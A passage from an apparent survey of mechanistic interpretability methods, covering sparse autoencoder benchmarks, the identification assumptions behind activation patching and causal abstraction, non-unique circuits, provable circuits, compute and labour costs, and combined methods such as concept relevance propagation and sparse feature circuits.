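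Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In their most successful control, each dictionary entry had to stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting direction. They compared it with a normal autoencoder on three tests:

| Test | Normal | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| predicting activity from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| recognising a concept, such as a profession, from single entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
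| changing one fact about a subject and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less bad for autoencoders than they look, because the restricted version could still learn a good deal. An entry that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with a random direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned one. Freezing the directions completely reduced explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 and the score for changing facts from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. In one setting, though, the frozen directions recognised concepts as well as the normal autoencoder did, with both scoring 0.70. With tens of thousands of entries, some will match a concept by chance.

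Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than of autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports this reading. For an autoencoder on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, two single runs of the test for recognising concepts from single entries could be told apart only if their scores differed by at least 0.035, which is more than the 0.03 gap in the table. On two other popular benchmarks, scores sometimes fell as an autoencoder trained for longer. The most reliable benchmark used 113 datasets instead of five, but it also had trouble distinguishing similar designs.

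### Comparisons with simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders can be tested on practical tasks without knowing the true features, by checking whether they improve the result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers that use an autoencoder's learned features with classifiers that use the activations directly. The autoencoder-based classifiers occasionally did better on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Autoencoders also seemed to help find spurious correlations and faulty data, but the researchers then achieved similar results without them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a pattern of early gains disappearing once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

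Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes trained directly on the activations, so the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

These comparisons don't test everything that advocates of dictionaries value, because a dictionary can reveal things that nobody has labelled, whereas a linear probe needs labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also mentions earlier successes, in which autoencoder features helped to remove bias from a classifier, and ablating them worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions. But each of these studies examined a single case, and some used weaker baselines than others.

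A favourable result from October 2026 covers more ground. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used dictionaries to find matching items in different formal systems, such as the same mathematical problem in two languages for computer-checked proofs. They ran each item through a language model, recorded which dictionary entries were active, and gave rare entries more weight:

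weight of an entry = log(N / (1 + n))

Here N is the number of items, and n is the number that activate the entry. An entry that is active on every item gets a weight of zero.

This method beat the model's own activations on all 12 tasks with Gemma-2-9B and on 11 with Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the results for matching problems written in Lean 4 to those in two other languages. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right match, so a score of 1 means the right match always ranked first.

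| Method | Metamath | HOL Light |
|---|---|---|
| comparing the text | 0.615 | 0.741 |
| the model's own activations | 0.210 | 0.539 |
| random dictionary, weighted | 0.146 | 0.349 |
| learned dictionary, unweighted | 0.095 | 0.493 |
| learned dictionary, weighted | 0.661 | 0.898 |

Korznikov and colleagues had looked for differences like the gap between the two weighted dictionaries and mostly not found them. The random dictionary is also a fairer control than the restricted autoencoder, because it learned nothing. The learned dictionary's advantage over simple baselines is less impressive. For Metamath, comparing the text did almost as well, and a model built for retrieval did better on most of the mathematics. Without the weighting, the learned dictionary usually did worse than the activations it came from.

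Matching two databases also doesn't show that their entries predict the language model's output. An entry for "railway station" can help to match them even if the model never uses that feature to predict the next word.

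## Whether a successful intervention identifies the mechanism

An analyst can test whether a language model uses an entry such as "railway station" by removing it and checking whether the predictions change. If they do, the removal had an effect on those prompts. Analysts usually make the stronger claim that this entry, head or circuit is the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues say that circuit ablation shows the effect of one chosen ablation, "not yet a unique localisation". If several explanations predict the same result, the experiment can't be used to tell which is right. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can't be told apart without a magnet.

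### What has to hold between the effect and the claim

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) uses the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions under which an effect supports a claim about a mechanism. Activation patching needs at least three such assumptions.

An intervention can identify the mechanism only if no other pathway interferes. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, backup heads compensated for most of the loss when the name mover heads were removed. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a component is unimportant. A large effect can also mislead if the patch activates a pathway that is normally idle.

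The patched state should also be one that the network can reach. Suppose the small network from the first section, y = 2·h1 + h2, only receives inputs of 0 or 1, and y of at least 0.5 counts as "yes". One analyst describes the last step as "h1 or h2", and another as "h1 or h2, but not both". Both descriptions are correct on every input, because the two units are never active together. Patching h2 from (1,0) into the run on (1,1) gives y = 3, a "yes", which favours the first description. But no input puts the network in that state, so the experiment provides evidence about the weights but none about how the network handles its actual inputs.

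Finally, the output measure has to capture the behaviour. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, imagine a model that gives the right one of two names a probability of 0.505 before a patch and 0.5025 after it. The patch halves the logit difference, but the model still gives the same answer. Counting changed answers, on the other hand, can miss small effects. By that measure, no single attention head in layer 8 of GPT-2 small carried any information about the position of the names, although Wang and colleagues had traced the position signal partly to two heads there. The signal may be spread over many heads, as Wu and colleagues conclude, or each head's effect may be too small to change an answer on its own.

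### A direction that works through an idle pathway

Because features often correspond to directions and not to units, researchers also patch along a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, a is the activation on the current input and a′ the activation on another input, then

patched activation = a + (a′·v − a·v)·v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradients to find a direction in activation space along which swapping activations between inputs changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that the swap can succeed even if the network doesn't use that direction when it runs normally.

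Their simplest example is a network that copies its input through three hidden units, which I will call p, q and r.

The output is 2·q + r. Unit p copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit q is connected to the output but is always 0. Unit r copies the input and passes it to the output.

| Run | p | q | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
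| input 1, with r patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| input 1, patched from input 5 along the direction midway between p and q | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches make the network behave as if the input were 5, but only r carries the signal in a normal run. The last patch works because p differs between the two inputs and q can influence the output. Patching along a direction that combines p and q uses the difference in p, which normally has no effect on the output, to change q.

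Transformers offer plenty of material for such combinations. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal that tells the name movers which name to avoid. They searched the MLP block of layer 8, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names:

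| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| the whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

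A figure above 100 per cent means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name above the right one after patching. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP block, the effect mostly depended on the part of the direction that cannot influence the output, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so finding such a direction reveals little about what the block has learned.

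The numbers would be the same if the MLP block contained two position signals that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because almost every MLP block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, object that the test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, they patched only the connected part of the direction for r. The output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, although r carries the signal. The output fell short because they left the connected part shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescale it, which brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make matters worse. But the misleading combination of p and q gives the same rescaled direction, so it passes too. With or without rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish r from the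 misleading combination in this network. Comparing the direction with the whole component, as in the table, is a more useful check.

Their other main objection is that the effect is too small. They see changing 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, compared with about 85 per cent in their own work on the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that circuits often have several components contributing to the same signal, and that three components with this effect would be enough to change the answer. Both points are reasonable. The direction in the residual stream has a larger effect, but that alone doesn't make it the right one. Better evidence is that it closely matches the direction the name movers are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, and that the S-inhibition heads write to it.

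### Editing a fact where tracing did not find it

Researchers often check a localisation by changing the component they have found. If a fact is stored in a particular layer, editing that layer should be the best way to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, reproduced correctly.

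They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, restored the MLP activations of five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then made the model give a chosen false answer using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP weight matrix.

Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually intervene, but the edits still worked. Hase and colleagues scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. The average was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer they tested except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7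 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation in success for tracing to explain, so these figures alone overstate the problem. But Hase and colleagues also tested other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation.

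Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods answer different questions. Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, and editing shows where a change can override it. Makelov and colleagues suggest how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. They approximated ROME edits by interventions along one direction of the MLP activations. When they removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, almost none of the effect remained. An edit may therefore work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. So a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model normally stores a fact. Tracing may still be right about that, even if it is a poor guide to where to edit.

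### Several explanations that pass every test

These cases don't show whether stricter tests would single out one explanation. Nobody can examine all the alternatives in a large model, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

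They searched in both of the ways researchers use. Starting from the network, they listed its circuits, kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and looked for logic gates that matched the units' activations. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of units where every interchange intervention gave the output the algorithm predicted.

Neither search produced a unique explanation. Many circuits computed XOR without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. There were only two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in more than one place. These explanations conflict because they differ on the network's intermediate steps or on where those steps occur. For example, a network can compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

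A network with four possible inputs allows few tests that could rule out a wrong explanation. Language models allow many more tests, but they also contain far more candidate circuits. The experiment therefore shows that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but it doesn't show how often they fail to give one in practice. The interchangeable circuits found in Pythia models suggest that the problem isn't confined to toy networks.

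### Causal abstraction with an unrestricted translation

Causal abstraction requires a translation between the network's activations and the variables of the proposed algorithm. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites an argument by Sutter and colleagues that causal abstraction alone may not be enough to understand a mechanism. The problem is that an analyst can match almost any network to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated.

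For example, a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and one of its layers has different activations for every input. One analyst claims that the network first computes x + y, and another that it first computes y + z. Each runs the network on (1,2,3) and replaces the claimed intermediate sum with its value from (4,5,7). The output should be 9 + 3 = 12 under the first algorithm and 1 + 12 = 13 under the second.

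Since the activations differ for every input, a sufficiently complicated translation can work like a lookup table:

1. It reads both inputs from their activations.
2. It works out which answer the chosen algorithm predicts after the swap.
3. It inserts the activations of some input that really has this answer, such as (1,5,7) for 13.

The network then outputs 13, as the second analyst predicted. With a different table, it outputs 12, as the first analyst predicted. Both algorithms pass every test, but the translation performs the computation that the analysts attribute to the network.

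DAS rules out such tables by allowing only linear changes of coordinates. The conclusion then assumes that the network represents the variables along directions, which may be true, but the swap doesn't test it. A linear translation can also match a trivial algorithm if the training data are too narrow. Wu and colleagues make this criticism of Makelov and colleagues' experiment on factual recall, which trained each direction on one pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than return the other fact's answer.

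### The audit of May 2026

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them explicitly. Five papers treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the measure from the claim, and three did so in part. The two that made the distinction were both mainly critiques of existing methods.

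The sample is too small and selective to show how common this is. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Some of the coding is also debatable. The audit records no test that could have refuted the assumptions of the paper on the indirect-object circuit, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported large gaps.

Two people then coded a set of 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds little evidence, because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the full paper has such a section. They also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). Either 19 or 26 papers used a measure in place of an assumption, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements.

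### Stated assumptions, hypothesis tests and benchmarks

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, explain what evidence would count against each, and describe how the conclusion would change if one were false. For the indirect-object circuit, one assumption would be that patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway. Stating this would have given reviewers something specific to ask about. Lin and Liu accept that such lists could become a formality.

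Some researchers may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position in which an explanation only has to predict or control the network's behaviour. A developer who wants to change one answer may be satisfied with any edit that works, but someone who claims that a model can produce an answer in only one way has to rule out alternatives. Joshi and colleagues add that assumptions matter even for practical uses, because they indicate when a result should carry over to new conditions.

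A hypothesis test can show that a proposed circuit matches the full model better than most random circuits of the same size. If only three of 1,000 random circuits matched the model as well, that would be good evidence that the choice of components matters. The proposed circuit still might not be unique, since each of the perfect XOR circuits could pass the same test.

Benchmarks let researchers compare methods on the same tasks. Sengupta and colleagues report that on the MIB benchmark, attribution methods often locate circuits better than sparse autoencoder features do. The clearest benchmarks use networks built to run a known algorithm, like the two tiny transformers on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC. Researchers can check whether a method finds the mechanism built into such a network. Success doesn't show that no other description of the network would pass the same tests, or that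 the method would work equally well on a network whose mechanism arose in training.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Most circuit tests use a limited set of inputs, so a circuit may fail on an input just beside one that passed. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. They require that

|circuit output − network output| ≤ δ

for every input in a continuous region, such as all images whose pixels differ from a given image by at most a small amount. A separate guarantee covers the components outside the circuit, whose activations may take any values that inputs in a chosen region can produce. This limits those activations to values that the network can really produce, but it doesn't remove the worry about unreachable states. The circuit runs on one input while the other components take their values from another, and no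 single input may produce that combination.

To check a circuit, the researchers join it to the full network and give the combined network to a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on the outputs over the whole region. They start with all components and remove one at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier can certify the result.

They compared this with a standard search that tests only the sampled images. On four image tasks, between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent of the circuits from the standard search held throughout the region. All the certified circuits did, because the certified search accepts only circuits that hold throughout it. On average, the certified circuits were only slightly larger than the standard ones.

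The networks were tiny. One had 31 neurons and 10,479 parameters, and the others had 8 to 72 convolutional filters. Each circuit in these comparisons covered only three images and their immediate surroundings. Finding a certified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, depending on the task, while the standard search took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

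Even if a circuit is proven to match the network, other circuits may match it too. Hadad and colleagues describe a logical network that combines six components by XOR and always outputs its second input, x2. One component holds x2, so it forms a circuit by itself. Two other components hold x1 and "x1 XOR x2", which together also give x2, though neither does alone. Both circuits are correct on every input and contain nothing unnecessary, yet they have no component in common.

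## What each family costs in computation and labour

Certifying a circuit takes minutes of computing time even in a tiny network. An analyst may need computation once per model, for example to train a dictionary, and again for each explanation. People may also have to spend time reading the result.

The simplest unit of computation is the forward pass, one run of the network on one input. A backward pass, which computes gradients, takes as much computation as one or two forward passes, depending on whether it includes gradients for the weights. In the estimates below, a backward pass equals two forward passes, as in Vigouroux and Sharkey.

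### Optimised images

Feature visualisation needs no training, so nearly all its computation goes into individual images. Gustav and colleagues ran 8,192 optimisation steps per image, each with one forward and one backward pass. Their 20 class visualisations, for nine tissue types and eleven cancers, therefore took about 164,000 steps. An activation atlas with a grid of 20 by 20 cells takes 3.3 million steps, or slightly fewer if some cells are empty. For one model they made atlases of all 24 layers, using a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells. Those atlases took up to 20 million steps in total, although the passes for early layers can stop partway through the network.

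To limit the work, they made images from only one of the five models they had trained for each task. The five models shared a frozen backbone and differed only in the last layer, so this choice makes little difference to atlases of the layers below. But the class visualisations might have looked different for the other four.

Collecting dataset examples takes much less computation. One run through the 100,000 tissue images in their main dataset takes 100,000 forward passes and finds the strongest examples for every unit in the network. Optimising four images takes about as much computation. In the prediction experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues, dataset examples helped people at least as much as optimised images did, so the extra computation did not make people's predictions more accurate.

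### Contribution scores

A relevance map takes one forward pass and roughly one backward pass. Integrated gradients repeats both at every step along the path, so 50 steps take about 50 times as much computation.

Computing exact Shapley values for n features takes 2ⁿ forward passes, or 1,048,576 for 20 features. A photograph divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches has 196 features and about 10⁵⁹ combinations, so analysts have to estimate the values from a sample. Switching on 20 features one at a time in a random order takes at most 21 passes, so 1,000 random orders take about 21,000.

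The error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the small network from the first section, x1 contributes 1 or 2 at the input (1,1), depending on the order. An average over 100 random orders is typically off by 0.05, and an average over 10,000 by 0.005. The average approaches the Shapley value of 1.5, but removing x1 lowers the output by 2. More samples therefore won't give an analyst the effect of removal, which a single extra run would measure.

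### Training a dictionary

Training sparse autoencoders takes a lot of compute, but it is done once, and each explanation then needs little more than a forward pass. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The work used over 20 per cent of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the total as about 15 per cent of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. That total includes autoencoders for a smaller model and parts of a larger one, so those for the 9B model alone took less.

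Many research groups have enough computing power to train a single autoencoder. Training one with 131,000 entries took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. For image models, *SPARC* (2025) cites a training time of about three days on one graphics card for an earlier autoencoder.

Storing activations is a further expense. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole suite took about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues still found that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. With the activations on disk, training a second autoencoder from another random seed takes another day on the chips but no further runs of the language model. Checking which features reappear therefore takes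 fairly little extra computation.

Google DeepMind (2025) followed this with a suite for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Building it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Because the company released both suites, other analysts can use them without training their own.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can write to all later layers, are harder to scale. A 20-layer model has 210 pairs of a layer to read from and a layer to write to, and a 40-layer model has 820. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation so that it grew roughly linearly with the number of layers, but the number of parameters still grew quadratically. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

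### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition can take more computation than training the model it explains. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their four-layer language model on about 52 billion tokens and its decomposition on about 13 billion. But each step of the decomposition needs four forward and backward passes through the decomposed model, one for the random ablations and three for the adversarial ones. By Vigouroux and Sharkey's counting rules, each pass takes about 2.3 times as much computation as a pass through the original model, because the 38,912 available parts involve more multiplications than the matrices they replace.

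Together with the forward passes through the original model, this comes to roughly 2.4 times the compute used to train that model. The true figure is higher because the estimate omits the auxiliary network that predicts which parts are needed, and that network is more than twice as wide as the model. The estimate also covers only the final run. Applying the method to a new model usually means adjusting six settings, three of which typically need extensive tuning, so failed runs will add to the total.

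Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the compute needed by decomposing only what the model needs for chosen inputs. Their decomposition for CSS took about 7 per cent of the compute of the full decomposition and yielded 1,638 parts instead of 9,972. Even for this single kind of text, it took at least a sixth of the compute used to train the model.

The saving also comes with a loss of detail. When the only chosen inputs were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the method found 77 parts, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 parts on the same inputs. One reason is that two parts always active together on the chosen inputs can merge into one. There was also preliminary evidence that the CSS decomposition had missed some redundant mechanisms, which would matter to anyone who wanted to erase every copy of a fact from a model.

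### Patching every edge

Causal interventions usually need no training, but the number of experiments grows quickly. Méloux and colleagues give the cost of measuring the exact effect of every edge:

forward passes = 2 × edges × samples

Conmy and colleagues counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, so testing every edge on 100 prompts takes 6.4 million passes. Half of these are clean runs, which are the same for every edge, so an analyst can skip most of them by storing the results. Attribution patching needs only a clean run, a corrupted run and one backward pass per prompt. The last row below is for a variant that averages the gradient over five steps.

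| Method, for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact effects | 6,400,000 | 0 | 6,400,000 |
| attribution patching | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| attribution patching, five steps | 700 | 500 | 1,700 |

Attribution patching therefore takes about 16,000 times less computation. Exact measurement is still possible on a model this small, and would take less than two hours at an assumed 1,000 passes per second. But *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a model about 21 times as large, so 100 prompts would require 15.8 million passes. Méloux and colleagues restricted their exact measurements to GPT-2 small because of the computation required.

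The estimates lose accuracy where the network isn't linear. One compromise is to use them to choose 1,000 promising edges and measure only those exactly, which takes 200,000 passes. This removes overestimated edges but misses any whose estimates were too low for them to be chosen.

The small network has such an edge, from x2 to h2. At (1,1), h2 is off, so the gradient through the edge is zero and attribution patching scores it zero. But setting x2 to zero on this edge alone turns h2 on and raises the output from 2 to 3. Using more prompts like this one would not put the edge on the shortlist.

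### Finding the smallest circuit

Knowing the effect of every edge doesn't reveal the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, because edges can compensate for each other. With 32,000 edges, there are 2^32,000 possible circuits. A clever algorithm might avoid checking most of them, but *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, citing 2025 work by Adolfi and colleagues, describes the search as a combinatorial problem that is known to be intractable. This means that no practical algorithm is expected to solve every case, though some networks may still be easy.

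Practical algorithms therefore remove one component at a time, which takes roughly one test per component. The resulting circuit may be larger than the smallest possible one, even if every component left in it is necessary. In the logical network that Hadad and colleagues describe, one component is sufficient on its own, but a search that removes it first will end with the pair that can replace it. Testing each removal on more inputs wouldn't help, because both circuits are correct on every input.

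*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* avoids the search by keeping a score for every edge instead of deciding which edges belong to the circuit. This takes less computation, but someone then has to interpret 79,000 scores.

### Hours of human work

This work often costs more in labour than in computation. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The circuits were attribution graphs, made with the method in *Circuit Tracing*. At three hours each, 100 prompts would take one person more than seven weeks of full-time work. Anthropic also said the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, so those hours don't produce a complete explanation.

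Reading pictures is quicker per item. If four pathologists each labelled all 400 cells of an atlas at 15 seconds per cell, they would spend less than seven hours in total. But a label is a much smaller result than an account of how a model reached an answer. Testing a label properly also takes longer than assigning one. To test a single curve detector, one researcher sorted more than 800 photographs by hand.

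Large dictionaries have too many features to label by hand. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million, and labelling them at one minute each would take one person about 250 working years. Language models now do most of this labelling. Bushnaq and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 10,000 parts of the weights. The model read up to 30 passages of 41 tokens for each part, so the passages totalled at most 12.3 million tokens. The researchers left out parts that were active too rarely to give enough examples for a reliable label.

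Automated labelling takes little human labour, but explaining a behaviour also requires working out how the labelled parts work together, which is slower and still depends on people. Bushnaq and colleagues traced these interactions by hand for a few prompts and behaviours, and followed only small sections of the graphs. They intend to automate this step as well.

### Where more computation helps

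More computation reduces random error, but it can't correct a systematic error or make a choice that belongs to the analyst.

Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of an edge often varies between prompts by about half its average, so the average over 100 prompts is typically within 5 per cent of the true average. The gradient-based estimates vary by at least their average, so an analyst needs at least 400 prompts for the same precision. Even so, 400 prompts take only about 1,600 forward passes, compared with 6.4 million for exact effects on 100 prompts. Random noise is therefore a weak reason to measure exact effects. A stronger reason is systematic error, such as the score of zero for the edge from x2 to h2, which repeating the estimate does not change.

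Researchers with a larger budget still have to decide which question to ask. Méloux and colleagues corrupted GPT-2 small's prompts by adding random noise to the input, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The components that appeared important changed with the strength, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at around 0.2. Running more prompts at one strength makes the result more precise only for that strength. Researchers also have to choose a dictionary size. A larger dictionary takes more computation to train, yet Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds as dictionaries grew.

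Some of the most useful checks need almost no extra computation. An analyst who stores the score of every edge for each of 100 prompts has 3.2 million numbers, which an ordinary computer can handle. To see how much a circuit depends on the choice of prompts, the analyst can resample the prompts 100 times, as Méloux and colleagues recommend, and each time average the stored scores and select a new circuit. The analyst needs to run the network again only to test how well the resulting circuits work.

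## Whether combining the families makes up for their weaknesses

More computation can't correct a method's systematic errors, so many researchers try to correct them with a method from another family. *Circuit Tracing* describes four steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing the parts, working out how they interact, and validating the result. Researchers usually find the parts with a sparse autoencoder or transcoder. The examples that activate each part most strongly suggest what it means. Researchers then use attribution scores to estimate how the parts affect each other, and interventions to test the resulting account.

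In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) compares this to how biologists and neuroscientists explain mechanisms. They break a system into parts and operations, then work out which part performs which operation.

### Concept relevance propagation

A heat map from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shows which region of a photograph mattered, but not what the network recognised there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, make a separate map for each hidden unit. The analyst chooses a unit c and lets relevance flow back only through it:

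Rⱼ←ₖ = (zⱼₖ / zₖ)·Rₖ if k = c, and 0 otherwise

This is the basic LRP rule with one condition added. In the small network at (1, 0.25), the basic rule gave x2 a total score of 0. The separate maps score x2 at 0.5 through h1 and −0.5 through h2, so x2 does matter, but its two effects cancel.

To interpret a unit, the analyst collects the images in which it was most relevant to the prediction, instead of those in which it was most active. These sets of images can differ. Achtibat and colleagues found several units in an image classifier that all responded to buttons or keys. When the model recognised a laptop, the unit for keyboard keys counted towards that prediction and the units for round buttons counted against it. For a remote control, the reverse was true.

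The researchers also used an intervention to check a heat map. In a photograph of a safe, the map highlighted a watermark. They found the 20 units most relevant to that region and set them to zero one after another. The units had helped the model, but it could still recognise the safe without them, so judging by the map alone would have exaggerated the watermark's role. One of these units also helped the model to recognise pumas' whiskers and spiders' webs, so removing it altogether could make the model worse at recognising those.

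Achtibat and colleagues compared the combination with single methods in a user study. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a black border around the image. Participants saw explanations and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Explanation | Influence correctly detected | Influence correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|
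| concept maps with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a coarser kind of heat map | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, although they did little better than chance. Those who saw the combination gave the lowest ratings for clarity. The combination's advantage is large, but participants knew which flaw to look for. No group saw example images without the maps, so the study doesn't show how much each part of the combination contributed.

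Both parts also depend on LRP, so if an LRP rule assigns relevance to the wrong unit, the map and the example images will both be misleading.

### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) combines sparse autoencoders with activation patching. It treats each dictionary entry as a component of the network and adds an error term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It then estimates each component's indirect effect from gradients and keeps the components with the largest effects.

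In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison is not quite fair, because some of the components are error terms, and a single error term can contain everything the autoencoder missed at one point in the network. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the error terms from the residual stream.

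The comparison also depends on which values are treated as neurons. Marks and colleagues used the numbers each block writes to the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used the units inside the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method, about 200 of these units reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. The dictionary's advantage in 2024 may have come partly from a weak baseline.

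Marks and colleagues examined one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Its 86 components formed a clear procedure: detect whether the subject is singular or plural, carry this information past the end of the inserted clause, and promote the matching verb form. But the circuit accounted for only 21 per cent of the model's performance. The researchers had set a high threshold for including components, to keep the number small enough to label.

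The combination did better on a practical task. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then read the entries in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. The lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent, and to 89.0 per cent after retraining. Removing neurons instead of entries raised this lowest accuracy to only 41.5 per cent.

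This is good evidence for the division of labour, because the person needed readable parts to decide what to remove, and the accuracy on balanced data showed whether the decision was right. But gender is easy to recognise, and the person might have missed a subtler bias.

### From Dallas to Austin

The most ambitious combination is the attribution graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used one in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had worked out that the state was Texas or had memorised the answer.

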